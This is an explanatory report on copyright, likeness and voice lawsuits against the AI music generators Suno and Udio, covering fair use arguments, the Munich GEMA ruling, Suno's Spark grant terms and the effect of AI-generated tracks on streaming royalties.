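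Tony Justice, a country singer who also drives a truck full-time, releases music on his own label, 5th Wheel Records. His song "Last of the Cowboys" has more than eight million streams. Justice could negotiate the price of a licence with Suno himself, and no label would use the money to pay off an old advance. He says Suno and Udio simply took his songs. Artists who work with Believe can now take part in Suno's new products, but nothing public suggests that this pays them for the training of Suno's older models.

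Independent artists and a publisher have therefore gone to court themselves, with some claims that the major labels haven't made:

| Case | Filed | Federal court | What it adds to the labels' claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice v. Suno | June 2025 | Massachusetts | Copying of compositions; infringing output |
| Justice v. Udio | June 2025 | Southern New York | Infringing output, which the judge dismissed with permission to try again |
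| Woulard v. Suno, Woulard v. Udio | October 2025 | Northern Illinois | Misuse of voice data and identity |
| Round Hill v. Suno | August 2026 | Northern California | Probably copying of compositions |
| Isbell v. Suno | August 2026 | Massachusetts | Misuse of identity and voice data, with no copyright claim |

### The independent artists' class actions

Justice's two cases are proposed class actions, in which a few named plaintiffs ask to represent everyone with a similar claim. The proposed class covers independent artists, songwriters and producers whose work has been on streaming services since 1 January 2021, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist’s proposed class action against Suno*. The plaintiffs want injunctions and up to $150,000 for each infringed work.

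Like the labels, Justice accuses Suno of copying music for training and of bypassing YouTube's technical protections to obtain it. He also argues that some songs Suno generates are unauthorised "derivative works", meaning new works based on existing ones. On 20 August 2026, Judge F. Dennis Saylor, who is also hearing the labels' case, dismissed only a claim under a Tennessee consumer law, which the plaintiffs said they had cited by mistake, and let the rest go forward. Suno hadn't asked him to dismiss the central claim about copying for training.

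The New York case has gone less well. In May, Judge Alvin Hellerstein dismissed the musicians' claim about derivative works but allowed their claim that Udio circumvented protections on YouTube and Spotify, as MLex's *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians* (2026) reports. He let the musicians amend the dismissed claim.

David Woulard, a firefighter and songwriter in Chicago, leads a second group. Woulard's complaint against Suno names ten plaintiffs, and the group alleges violations of copyright and of Illinois laws on biometric privacy and publicity rights. In March 2026, Google became the fourth AI developer the group had sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Becomes Indie Artists’ Fourth AI Music Copyright Target* (2026). The Woulard and Justice classes probably overlap, so judges may have to decide which lawyers represent whom.

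In June 2026, Hagens Berman, a much larger law firm, joined Delgado Entertainment Law in representing Justice's side in both cases. Hagens Berman is best known for a tobacco settlement that it values at $260 billion. Its co-founder, Steve Berman, said that independent artists "stand to lose the most" from AI (Houghton, 2026, *Suno Offers Cash As Formidable Lawyer Joins Artists' Lawsuit*). Class-action lawyers usually get paid only if they win or settle, so it helps Justice's side to have a firm that can afford to wait years for payment.

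At least 1,300 people had signed up through Delgado's website by late July, according to *Class Action Lawyers Fight for Indie Artists Exploited by Generative AI Training* (Boisvert, 2026). That count measures support rather than the size of the class, because a class seeking damages, if a judge approves it, normally includes everyone who fits the definition unless they ask to leave.

### Round Hill's lawsuit

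Round Hill Music, a publisher, sued Suno on 17 August 2026 for damages that it says could approach or exceed $1 billion. At the maximum of $150,000 per work, $1 billion would require about 6,700 infringed works.

The major labels sued only over recordings, but publishers mainly own compositions. Round Hill's case could therefore matter even for Suno's licensed models, because some of Warner's recordings may be of songs that Round Hill publishes.

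Round Hill appears to be suing only on its own behalf, so Justice would get no money if Round Hill won. Round Hill's songwriters would get whatever share their publishing contracts give them.

### Jason Isbell and the use of musicians' names

Jason Isbell, an Americana songwriter with six Grammys, sued Suno on 31 August 2026 over the use of musicians' identities. The other original plaintiffs were David Lowery of Camper Van Beethoven, the blues musician Guy Forsyth and the saxophonist Ed Calle. The plaintiffs rely on Illinois' biometric privacy law and on publicity laws in 14 states and Puerto Rico, which let people control commercial uses of their identity.

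Isbell, Lowery and colleagues' *Class Action Complaint* (2026) argues that a label can't license a performer's identity just because it owns the performer's recordings. The proposed class therefore includes artists whose labels have deals with Suno, unless the artists themselves gave written consent. It could also include session musicians, if Suno responds to their names. Calle has played on more than 1,700 albums, and Isbell and colleagues compare an instrumentalist's tone to a recognisable voice.

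The musicians' lawyers tested Suno by typing in only artists' names. "Camper Van Beethoven" produced a song that Suno described as late-1980s alternative rock with touches of accordion and fiddle. "Jason isbell" produced an Americana track called "Paper Bell", with a picture of a paper bell, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*. The first result is better evidence that Suno recognised the musicians, because nothing in the band's name suggests an accordion, while the title "Paper Bell" may come partly from the "bell" in "Isbell".

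In July, a Suno spokesperson said that filters "block or prevent" users from entering specific artists' names, but in November the company told the court that it converts a name into a description, so that "Duran Duran" becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock". Klein (2026), in *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*, adds that the musicians found ways around the filter, such as by putting spaces between the letters of "taylor swift".

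If Suno converts musicians' names into tags, that would explain most of the tests. It could turn "Ed Calle" into "Latin jazz, saxophone" without its music model having learned anything under Calle's name. This explanation fits a newer test less well. The musicians entered "Willie Colón" into v6 and got trombone salsa with his name in the lyrics. Suno may use a separate program to write lyrics, but some part of the system evidently received the name.

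Suno's legal defence is that there is "nothing unlawful" about using a musician's name to describe a sound. Its lawyers compare a prompt to a producer asking for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe", and say that the First Amendment protects both. They also argue that federal copyright law lets anyone use a musical style, and that states can't restrict this through publicity rights.

Isbell and colleagues object to Suno selling a product that lets users control the output with a musician's name, though they say they don't claim to own any style. They cite *White v. Samsung* (1992), where a federal appeals court let the game-show host Vanna White sue over an advertisement with a robot in a wig and gown. I find their argument stronger for names than for sound. Suno could stop responding to names and still generate Americana, which the musicians accept anyone may make.

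The claim about voices is harder to assess. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a "voiceprint", and the musicians say Suno created voiceprints when it processed singers' recordings. They point out that Suno asks users who upload their own voices to consent to the processing of possible biometric data. But the musicians concede they can't see exactly how Suno trains its models, and a model can learn from thousands of singers without keeping a separate record of each one.

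Sixteen more plaintiffs joined on 24 November, including The Chicks and the estates of Willie Colón and the soul singer Sam Moore. They live in, or represent musicians from, more of the states whose laws the case relies on, which answers one of Suno's objections. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reports that Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss the next day because the new complaint had replaced the one Suno was attacking. The musicians therefore haven't yet won any of these arguments. Suno, which says the claims lack merit, can file another motion to dismiss.

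Elvis Presley's estate has since combined the two approaches. It sued Suno in California in November over copyright and the use of Presley's name and likeness, according to *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (Henderson, 2026).

### How can an artist prove that Suno used a song?

Justice's complaint lists about 100 Suno outputs that resemble other people's songs, but it doesn't identify any that copy his own. Saylor found it plausible that Suno had imitated Justice's songs too, and wrote that whether Justice could prove it was "a question for another day". Musicologize's *Another Suno Case Without a “Song B” In It* (2026) questions how far a case can go without a second song to compare with the original.

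A model's output resembling famous songs is also weak evidence that it will resemble obscure ones. A hit tends to appear in training data many times, in live versions and covers, so a model is more likely to reproduce it. Justice has a better chance with the claim about training, which requires evidence that Suno copied his recordings but not that its output resembles them.

Musicians can search AI Watchdog, *The Atlantic*'s search tool for training datasets, for clues about whether their work was used to train AI. The singer SZA is among those who have found their work there. The tool's creator, Alex Reisner, told Planet Money that he wanted to give people access to "some of the raw data" because it is hard to discuss the technology without knowing what went into it.

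Music datasets circulate among many developers, so finding a song in one doesn't show that Suno used it. Some datasets contain only links to recordings, so a match may not show that anyone copied the audio. Suno may also have used songs that aren't in these datasets, because it gathered recordings itself too.

Stolen Suno source code that became public in July 2026 indicated that the company had collected material from YouTube Music, Deezer and the lyrics site Genius. Suno has also admitted that it trained on essentially all the decent-quality music files on the open internet. Together, these make it likely that Suno copied any given song on YouTube Music, but they don't prove it.

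Suno's own records could show whether independent artists' songs are in its training data. Universal and Sony have already inspected that data and found more than 60,000 of their recordings, although Boisvert writes that the labels' lawsuits, unlike the class actions, don't demand its disclosure. The public can't see the data, so independent artists learned nothing about their own songs from the labels' search. Justice's lawyers can now ask for the same access.

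### Registration and the size of the class

An American artist owns the copyright in a song as soon as they record it, but generally has to register it with the US Copyright Office before suing for infringement. Artists can normally claim statutory damages of $750 to $150,000 per work only if they registered before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Someone who registered a 2022 song after hearing about Suno in 2025 would probably have to prove an actual loss or show that Suno profited from that song, both of which would be very difficult.

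Unregistered artists may do better with the claim about circumventing YouTube's protections. Courts have generally not required registration for such claims, and the law sets damages at $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Artists still need proof of ownership, such as agreements with co-writers and producers. Making Scene's *The Labels Aren’t Fighting AI. They’re Buying Into It* notes that licensing a song requires much the same paperwork as suing over one.

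None of these cases appears to have a certified class yet. To certify one, a judge must find that the questions the members share outweigh those that differ from person to person. Whether training is fair use is a shared question, but who owns each song, when the owner registered it and whether Suno copied it vary by member.

Authors overcame this problem in a case against Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. In July 2025, a federal judge certified a class limited to books that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries and whose copyrights had been registered in time. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Justice's lawyers would have a much stronger case for certification if they could match Suno's files to a list of registered songs.

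Isbell's lawyers avoid needing such a list by defining most of their classes by whether Suno accepts a musician's name as a prompt. Anyone can test that, although common names will cause problems. Publicity laws also vary by state, and some protect an identity only if it already had commercial value, which would be hard for many session musicians to show. As a fallback, the lawyers have proposed that the court decide the shared questions for everyone and leave the rest for later.

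Even a large victory might not bring each artist much. If the class had a million registered songs, the minimum damages would be $750 million, more than the roughly $650 million Suno raised in its last two funding rounds. Universal, Sony and Round Hill are also seeking money from Suno.

### Suno Spark

Suno also offers independent artists grants through a programme called Spark, which it launched on 25 June 2026, the same week that Hagens Berman joined the class actions. The grants range from thousands to tens of thousands of dollars per act, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno is paying grants to independent artists*. Applicants must be unsigned, at least 18 and releasing music under their own name. In return, Suno asks them to make at least one original song partly with Suno, publish it there and promote it in short videos, according to its *Project funding* page.

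The detailed terms caused an outcry. A clause headed "Good Vibes Only" originally barred artists from ever portraying Suno, its staff or its products "in a negative light". Stereogum's *$5.4B AI Music Company Suno Announces Indie Incubator* (2026) criticised the clause, and Houghton accused Suno of building "a human shield" against the lawsuits.

Suno seems to have narrowed the clause later. The version that mxdwn quotes forbids artists only to "disparage Spark or its participants", with the caveat that this "does not prevent you from speaking honestly about your experience". This is a substantial improvement, since artists could presumably criticise how Suno trained its models. It is still unclear whether the clause would allow an honest but harsh account of Spark itself.

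Other conditions are closer to an advertising contract than a grant. Under terms that took effect on 30 July, artists must submit promotional posts for written approval, and Suno can require them to reshoot or remove a post. They can't take paid or formal work promoting a rival AI music company until 60 days after their last Suno post. The original terms let Suno keep using their names and likenesses in its marketing after the programme ends. Suno says on its page that the creative direction of the videos is "up to you", which is hard to reconcile with the approval requirement.

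Suno responds to the broader criticism by saying that Spark supports human musicians. Sinclair and Nguyen (2026) write in *Introducing Spark* that emerging artists need money and exposure as well as tools, and that participants keep creative control and commercial rights. Suno requires artists to contribute meaningful creative input, such as original lyrics, vocals or playing, and lets them release their songs elsewhere. For an unsigned musician, $10,000 and full ownership of the song may well be better than a label's advance.

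Spark artists must also accept Suno's general terms of service, which could affect whether they can take part in the class actions. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) describes the September version as requiring binding individual arbitration, in which a private arbitrator, rather than a court, decides each user's claim separately. An earlier version gave new users 30 days to opt out by email. Whether such a clause covers training that took place before a musician joined is a separate legal question. The clause could also apply to musicians who open an account only to look for copies of their songs, as Suno told Saylor that Justice could do.

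Suno can train its AI on recordings that Spark artists upload, even if the artists own them. Under the terms ConductAtlas summarised in May, anyone who uploads a recording gives Suno a perpetual, royalty-free licence to use it for training.

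## What would a court ruling on AI training change?

How much Suno or Udio will pay to train on a recording depends partly on whether US law requires them to get permission. No American court appears to have decided whether training a music generator is fair use. If judges decide it is, AI companies will have much less reason to buy licences. If they decide it isn't, the labels can charge more, but session musicians and songwriters won't automatically get a share.

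### How the law affects the price of a licence

A company deciding whether to buy a licence can compare the price with the likely cost of going without. Leaving out lawyers' fees, the most it should be willing to pay is:

*highest price = (chance of losing in court × cost of losing) + value of the extras*

The extras might include studio-quality files, separate vocal and drum tracks, or permission for users to remix famous songs. To use invented numbers, suppose a company sees a 50% chance of losing a case that would cost it $400 million, and values the extras at $20 million. It should pay up to $220 million for a licence. A final ruling that training is fair use would reduce the licence's value to the $20 million of extras, while a ruling the other way would increase it to as much as $420 million, if the company could raise the money.

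The label has a minimum price too, normally enough to cover the income it expects to lose to AI-generated songs. But a label that expects to lose in court may accept less, since the AI company could soon be able to use the recordings without paying. Similarly, Spencer West's *What Sony Music v. Suno Means for the Music Business* predicts that a win for Suno would give AI companies leverage to treat recordings mainly as data, while a win for the labels would let them charge before training begins. Warner settled without knowing which side would win, so its undisclosed price presumably reflects both companies' guesses.

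### Which lawsuits are left?

Universal and Sony have two cases against Suno, and Sony has two against Uncharted Labs, the company behind Udio.

| Case | Federal court | Recordings | Latest known step | Summary judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and Sony v. Suno, June 2024 | Massachusetts | 560 | New schedule set on 30 October 2026 | Motions due 22 June 2027 |
| Universal and Sony v. Suno, September 2026 | Massachusetts | 60,202 | Suno asked for a pause on 30 October 2026 | No date |
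| Sony v. Udio, June 2024 | Southern New York | Sony's part of the original claim | Udio answered on 29 April 2026 | No public date |
| Sony v. Udio, July 2026 | Southern New York | Thousands | Sony filed its complaint | No public date |

Maximum damages in the second Suno case are about $9 billion, compared with $84 million in the first. Suno also pleads that any infringement was innocent, which could reduce the minimum to $200 a recording, or about $12 million for the second case. That argument will be hard to make because Suno admits using a downloading tool to take music from YouTube.

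Suno answered the second complaint on 20 October. Besides claiming fair use, it argues that it had a licence, that it copied too little to matter, and that the labels are misusing their copyrights to extend a monopoly, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). If a court accepted the misuse defence, the labels couldn't enforce those copyrights until the misuse ended.

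Ten days later, Suno asked Judge F. Dennis Saylor, who is hearing both cases, to pause the second until he rules on fair use in the first. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Suno considers the claims, facts and defences the same in both cases. Saylor had said in August that a parallel case could wait, so he may well agree, but he doesn't appear to have ruled on the request by early December. A pause would keep the $9 billion claim in the second case from moving towards trial while the two sides argue over 560 recordings in the first.

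Summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, is the most likely way to settle the fair use question. The first Suno case was once the next AI case in line for such a ruling. By March 2026, repeated extensions had moved the date to 8 January 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment in UMG Recordings v. Suno pushed back* (2026). Saylor has since given both sides until 22 June 2027 to file motions, so a decision before late 2027 looks unlikely. An appeal could add another year or two.

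Udio has argued fair use in New York in the same words Suno used in Massachusetts, and Latham & Watkins represents both companies. But appeals from Massachusetts and New York go to different courts, which could disagree.

### How the four fair use factors apply

US judges decide fair use by weighing four factors together, with no scoring formula: the purpose of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on its market. The company that claims fair use has to prove it.

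On the question of purpose, Suno describes training as a "back-end technological process, invisible to the public" that leads to a new, non-infringing product. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI* quotes the company calling this "quintessential fair use". Suno's best precedent is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training the chatbot Claude on books was fair because it was highly "transformative", meaning it served a new purpose.

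The labels can answer that Suno's purpose is much closer to theirs. A chatbot trained on novels also writes emails and computer code, while Suno generates music for people to listen to. Brooklyn Law School's *Music Copyright in the Gen AI Age* suggests a court could therefore find Suno's use not transformative. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court said a commercial use with much the same purpose as the original is harder to justify.

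Suno could reply that its subscribers pay to make music, not just to listen to it. Warner's chief executive has made the same distinction, describing the income from Suno as "creation-based". This argument would be more persuasive if users kept their songs to themselves, but many upload them to streaming services, where they compete with the labels' recordings for plays.

The nature of the work favours the labels, since copyright protects creative works like songs more strongly than factual ones. The labels can also point out that Suno copied whole recordings. But courts have allowed the copying of whole works when a new purpose required it and the public never saw the copies, as when Google scanned millions of books to build a search tool.

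The labels don't allege that Suno's songs infringe the recordings, which leaves a gap in their case on this point. The copyright in a recording doesn't cover imitations, so Suno can argue that the law is meant to allow competition from soundalikes and that the labels therefore can't count it as harm. The labels can reply that the factor concerns the copying's effect on their market, and that Suno couldn't have generated competing songs on this scale without copying.

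### Does a flood of new songs count as market harm?

The labels' main theory of harm is dilution, the loss of streaming royalties to AI-generated songs. The Recording Industry Association of America and the National Music Publishers' Association made the same argument in a joint brief in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026) reports that the brief relied partly on Suno's admission about the scale of its training.

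Judges disagree about dilution. Alsup rejected it, writing that even an "explosion of competing works" wasn't the kind of harm copyright law addresses. The law professor Edward Lee, quoted in the National Law Review, objects that under the theory, every AI output would count as harming every work in the training data. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days after *Bartz*, Judge Vince Chhabria took the theory seriously but ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had offered almost no evidence that its AI was hurting their sales.

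The labels will need better evidence than that, and their first expert reports are due on 28 January 2027. They also have a problem showing that the copying led to the competing songs. Suno says it built its current model, v6, without Universal's and Sony's recordings, though the two labels dispute this. If Suno is right and v6 produces as many competing songs as the old models did, Suno can argue that copying those recordings made little difference to the number of competing songs. But the labels could then say that Suno never needed to copy them without a licence.

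### Do the new deals prove that a licensing market exists?

The labels also count lost licence fees as harm. This argument can be circular, because Suno owed a fee only if training wasn't fair use, which is the question the court has to decide.

Courts have handled this problem in two ways. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), an oil company's scientists had photocopied journal articles, and the federal appeals court for New York counted the lost licence fees as harm because the publishers already sold photocopying licences. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), the same court let a publisher print small images of concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead. It refused to count the lost fee because copyright owners can't claim a market for transformative uses simply by offering to license them.

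The deals with Suno and Udio would therefore help the labels most if the judge had already decided that training isn't transformative. Both decisions bind the New York court that is hearing Sony's cases against Udio, but not Judge Saylor in Massachusetts. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both found training transformative and refused to count lost fees for training licenses as market harm. The law firm MBHB's *Harmonizing AI and Copyright* interprets recent decisions as requiring concrete evidence that a licensing market existed.

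Some of the deals are better evidence than others. Universal's deal with Udio and Warner's deal with Suno also ended lawsuits, so part of the money was probably paid to settle them. Merlin, Kobalt and Believe hadn't sued anyone, and STIM offers its AI licence to any company that meets its criteria. But even these licences came after the 2024 lawsuits, when AI companies already had reason to fear losing in court.

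Suno can also point out that it trained its earlier models before any of these deals existed. No single company could have licensed all of the "tens of millions" of recordings it admits using. But the law also counts markets that copyright owners were likely to develop, so the labels don't need to show that one company could have licensed everything. An AI company could have started with one large catalogue, as Suno has since done with Warner's.

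### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

The first federal appeals ruling on AI training went against the AI company Ross Intelligence. Ross wanted to build a rival to Westlaw that answered questions in plain language. Westlaw is a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters, and its editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in court opinions. Ross's contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a legal question with four to six passages from court opinions. It used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions, and the passages labelled "great" answers were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to those headnotes.

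On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled that Westlaw's headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them wasn't fair. The court upheld a partial judgment over 2,243 headnotes. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had copied the headnotes for a "highly similar purpose" and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. It ran advertisements comparing the two services, and some law firms switched.

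This weakens Suno's argument about invisible copying, because Ross lost even though it didn't show anyone the headnotes. Its users saw passages from court opinions, which anyone may copy. Songs are also more creative than headnotes. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the lower court found that the nature of the work and the amount copied favoured Ross, but that purpose and market harm outweighed them.

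But Ross's software only found existing text, while Suno generates new songs. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court stressed this wasn't a generative AI case. Jahner's *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (2026), published before the ruling, pointed out that Ross competed more directly with the company it copied than most AI developers do. A law firm that switched to Ross had little reason to keep paying for Westlaw, but a Suno subscriber may well keep paying for Spotify.

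The lower court's decision was more helpful to the labels on licensing. Judge Stephanos Bibas wrote that harm to "a potential market for AI training data is enough", whether or not Thomson Reuters had used the data to train its own legal search tools. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, criticised Bibas for barely engaging with earlier cases, but conceded that the market finding might be reasonable because Ross meant to replace Westlaw. An appeals court can uphold a judgment without adopting all its reasoning.

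The Third Circuit's ruling doesn't bind the courts in Massachusetts or New York, though the labels will cite it. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, thinks the ruling should worry generative AI companies (Madigan, 2026, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court did "a disservice to fair use". The ruling is a setback for Suno, but a judge who sees Suno's output as new music could distinguish its case from *Thomson Reuters*.

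### GEMA's win against Suno in Germany

Suno has already lost one case over training. GEMA, the German collecting society for songwriters and publishers, sued it over six songs, including Alphaville's "Forever Young" and Boney M.'s "Daddy Cool". On 31 July 2026, the Munich Regional Court ruled that Suno had infringed the compositions by copying them for training in the US, storing them in its v3.5 and v4 models, and giving users songs that recognisably reproduced them.

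GEMA had entered each song's lyrics, its title and a musical style, without describing the melody or harmony. It repeated the prompts between four and 176 times per song. The judges decided that such long, complex matches couldn't be chance, so the models must have memorised the music. In *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, Morrison Foerster expects the repeated prompts to be a focus of any appeal. The test is strong evidence that Suno's models had memorised parts of these hits, but weak evidence of how often ordinary users' prompts reproduce them.

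European law has a text and data mining exception that lets companies copy works to analyse them. The judges accepted that it could cover preparing music for training, but not keeping the songs in a model that can reproduce them. Suno couldn't use the exception anyway, because it had bypassed YouTube's copy protection to get the recordings.

The judges also applied US law to the training done in the US and decided all four fair use factors against Suno. According to SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), they relied heavily on the outputs, reasoning that Suno hadn't transformed the songs if it produced close copies, and that those copies could replace the originals. The American labels can't easily use that argument, because they don't claim that Suno's outputs infringe their recordings. It could be more useful to publishers and to songwriters like Tony Justice, who are suing over compositions.

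The Munich court ordered Suno to stop using the six songs for training in the US, storing them in its models, and offering those models in Germany. Each breach carries a 250,000 euro penalty, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*. Suno must also report its use of the songs since July 2023 and pay damages, which the court hasn't set. The damages may matter more than the ban because Suno said in September that it was retiring all its older models.

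GEMA lost a smaller claim, that Suno had made the songs available whenever users wanted them, because some took up to 176 attempts to produce. The judgment wasn't final when it came out. Green (2026) reports in *Humans 1, AI 0* that Suno called it a "fundamental mischaracterization" of its technology and of US law, and said it was considering an appeal. Suno doesn't appear to have announced whether it appealed.

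GEMA says in *Court rules in favour of music creators* that AI companies must now pay for licences. The ruling strengthens GEMA's demand for 30% of the companies' net income, at least in Germany. But GEMA doesn't license recordings, so the musicians who played on "Daddy Cool" have no claim through it.

### What happens to musicians if Suno wins?

A final ruling that Suno's training was fair use would let AI companies train on American recordings without permission. Existing licences wouldn't necessarily end, but Suno would have less reason to renew them at the same price. A musician's refusal to allow training would also have little effect in the US, whether or not the label respected it.

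AI companies would still need permission to remix particular recordings, make new versions of existing songs, or imitate a singer's voice in states that protect it. More of the licensing money would probably go to featured artists and songwriters whose work fans choose. Session musicians, whom fans rarely choose, would lose the chance of a general payment for training, which is their best chance of an AI royalty.

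The AFM could continue its lawsuit, since its claim depends on whether the labels licensed recordings for a new use, not on whether Suno needed the licence. But the union would be bargaining for a share of less money. Independent artists would lose much of their claim about training. Jason Isbell's case, which concerns names and voices, could continue.

Suno could also owe money for bypassing YouTube's protections, even if it won on fair use. Suno has called that claim "a gambit to try to evade application of the fair use doctrine", and argues that the law forbids breaking controls on access but not controls on copying. If the labels won on this claim, and Suno had taken all 60,202 recordings in the second case from YouTube, damages at $2,500 per recording could reach about $150 million.

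A court could also split its decision. Alsup approved of training on books that Anthropic had bought and scanned, but not of the permanent library it had built from pirated copies. A similar ruling on music might let an AI company train on recordings it had bought. At a hypothetical $1 a track, ten million tracks would cost $10 million, and AI companies would have little reason to pay much more for training alone. Featured artists would get their usual royalty on one sale of each track, and session musicians would normally get nothing.

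### What happens if Suno loses?

If Suno lost in court, licences would become much more valuable, and Suno would be under heavy pressure to settle because it almost certainly couldn't pay the maximum damages. Universal and Sony might therefore accept shares in Suno or a larger part of its future revenue. The labels could then keep the terms secret from musicians, as happened with Warner's deal.

Independent artists would benefit if the decision became final. American courts sometimes let new plaintiffs rely on an earlier ruling against the same defendant, so Justice might not have to argue the whole fair use question again. He would still have to prove that Suno copied his recordings, and Suno could argue that the effect on his market was different from the effect on the labels' market. If Suno settled with the labels before a ruling, Justice would have no decision to rely on.

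AI companies would still prefer large catalogues, since one contract with Universal covers far more music than thousands of contracts with individual artists. They might not train on many independent musicians' work at all. That would respect the wishes of artists who object to training, but they wouldn't be paid, and licensed AI songs would still compete with theirs.

### Why a label victory wouldn't automatically pay the players or songwriters

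Copyright damages go to the owner of the infringed copyright. In the Suno and Udio cases, the plaintiffs are record companies suing over recordings. The musicians who played on those recordings aren't plaintiffs and normally own no part of the copyrights.

Suppose a court awarded Universal $30,000 for one recording, and Universal's lawyers cost $10,000. If the featured artist's contract promised half of what was left, Universal would owe the artist $10,000, which it might keep to recoup an advance. The session guitarist would get no share under the copyright ruling. The songwriter wouldn't either, because the case doesn't cover the composition.

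Songwriters could benefit indirectly. Copying a recording also copies the song, so a ruling that training on recordings isn't fair use would help publishers such as Round Hill argue the same about compositions. But a publisher would have to bring that claim or negotiate its own licence, and the songwriter's share of any payment would depend on their contract.

Session musicians would have to rely on the new-use clause in the AFM's contract, which probably doesn't cover damages for unlicensed training. If the labels won and then sold Suno a licence, the AFM would have a better claim to part of that income, but only if a judge accepted its reading of the contract or the labels agreed to an AI rate in the next contract.

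## Is AI-generated music reducing musicians' income?

AI-generated music is very probably reducing some musicians' income, but nobody has reliably measured by how much. AI-generated tracks can take a share of streaming royalties and replace players and composers who would otherwise have been hired. AI companies may also owe musicians for training, which is harder to notice because unpaid fees don't show up as a drop in income. So far the streaming losses look small, and the evidence of lost work is mostly testimony.

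### How much listening goes to AI-generated music?

Deezer publishes the most detailed figures on AI uploads. When it began counting in January 2025, AI-generated tracks made up roughly 10% of daily uploads, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). A year later the share was 39%, according to Music Business Worldwide's running record, *Deezer*. In June 2026 the share passed 50% on peak days.

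Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) puts fully AI-generated music at only 1% to 3% of streams. Up to 85% of the streams those tracks got in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue. Fraudsters typically upload a track and have bots play it repeatedly to collect royalties. Deezer doesn't pay for the fraudulent streams it detects, and says the effect on human artists' royalties is "minimal" on its service.

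Deezer's policy explains part of the low figure. It keeps AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and had excluded more than 42 million by August 2026, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). A service that recommended AI-generated tracks could have a much higher share.

Apple Music's figures suggest that Deezer's policy isn't the only reason AI-generated tracks get little listening. Oliver Schusser, who runs Apple Music, said in April that more than a third of the tracks it receives are entirely AI-generated but that they get less than 0.5% of listening, AppleInsider reports. Apple collects information about AI use from record labels and distributors but wasn't showing it to listeners, according to 9to5Mac, so people weren't avoiding the tracks because of an AI tag.

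Spotify, which matters most to musicians' income, doesn't appear to publish a comparable figure. But Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that of more than 53,000 people who switched to Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one AI-generated track in their playlists. AI-generated music therefore reaches many listeners on other services, but one track in a large collection may account for very few plays.

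### Why half of uploads isn't half of royalties

Most large services divide royalties in proportion to plays, not uploads. Suppose a small service has 1,000 tracks, half of them AI-generated, and $10,000 in royalties to pay out for the month. The human tracks get 98,000 plays and the AI tracks get 2,000, of which 1,700 (85%) are fraudulent.

| What the service does | AI tracks' share of paid plays | Paid to AI tracks | Paid to human tracks |
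|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for every play | 2% | $200 | $9,800 |
| Removes the fraudulent plays | 0.3% | $31 | $9,969 |

AI-generated music would make up half the catalogue in both cases. A musician whose number of plays didn't change would lose 2% of their income from this service in the first case and 0.3% in the second.

People who warn about dilution often cite the number of uploads. The music lawyer John Strohm told Nashville Scene that each additional upload diminishes the value of every other stream, but this is true only if a person or bot plays the upload. Planet Money says AI music "is already stealing income from human musicians" but doesn't give an amount.

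Small percentages can still be a lot of money. Spotify paid out more than $11 billion in 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify says it paid out over $11bn to the music industry*. If AI-generated tracks took 0.3% of that, other rights holders would lose about $33 million a year, or about $220 million at 2%. The loss would also be uneven. Someone who makes piano music for studying could lose far more than the average if listeners switched to AI-generated piano music, because that musician's own plays would fall too.

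Fraud is the best-documented way AI-generated tracks have taken money from musicians. In 2026 a North Carolina musician pleaded guilty to a streaming fraud that used hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs (Venable, 2026). Services recover some of this money. In 2025 Apple excluded about two billion manipulated streams, not all of them of AI-generated music, and returned the royalties to the pool. The total lost to fraud is unknown because services can't count what they fail to detect.

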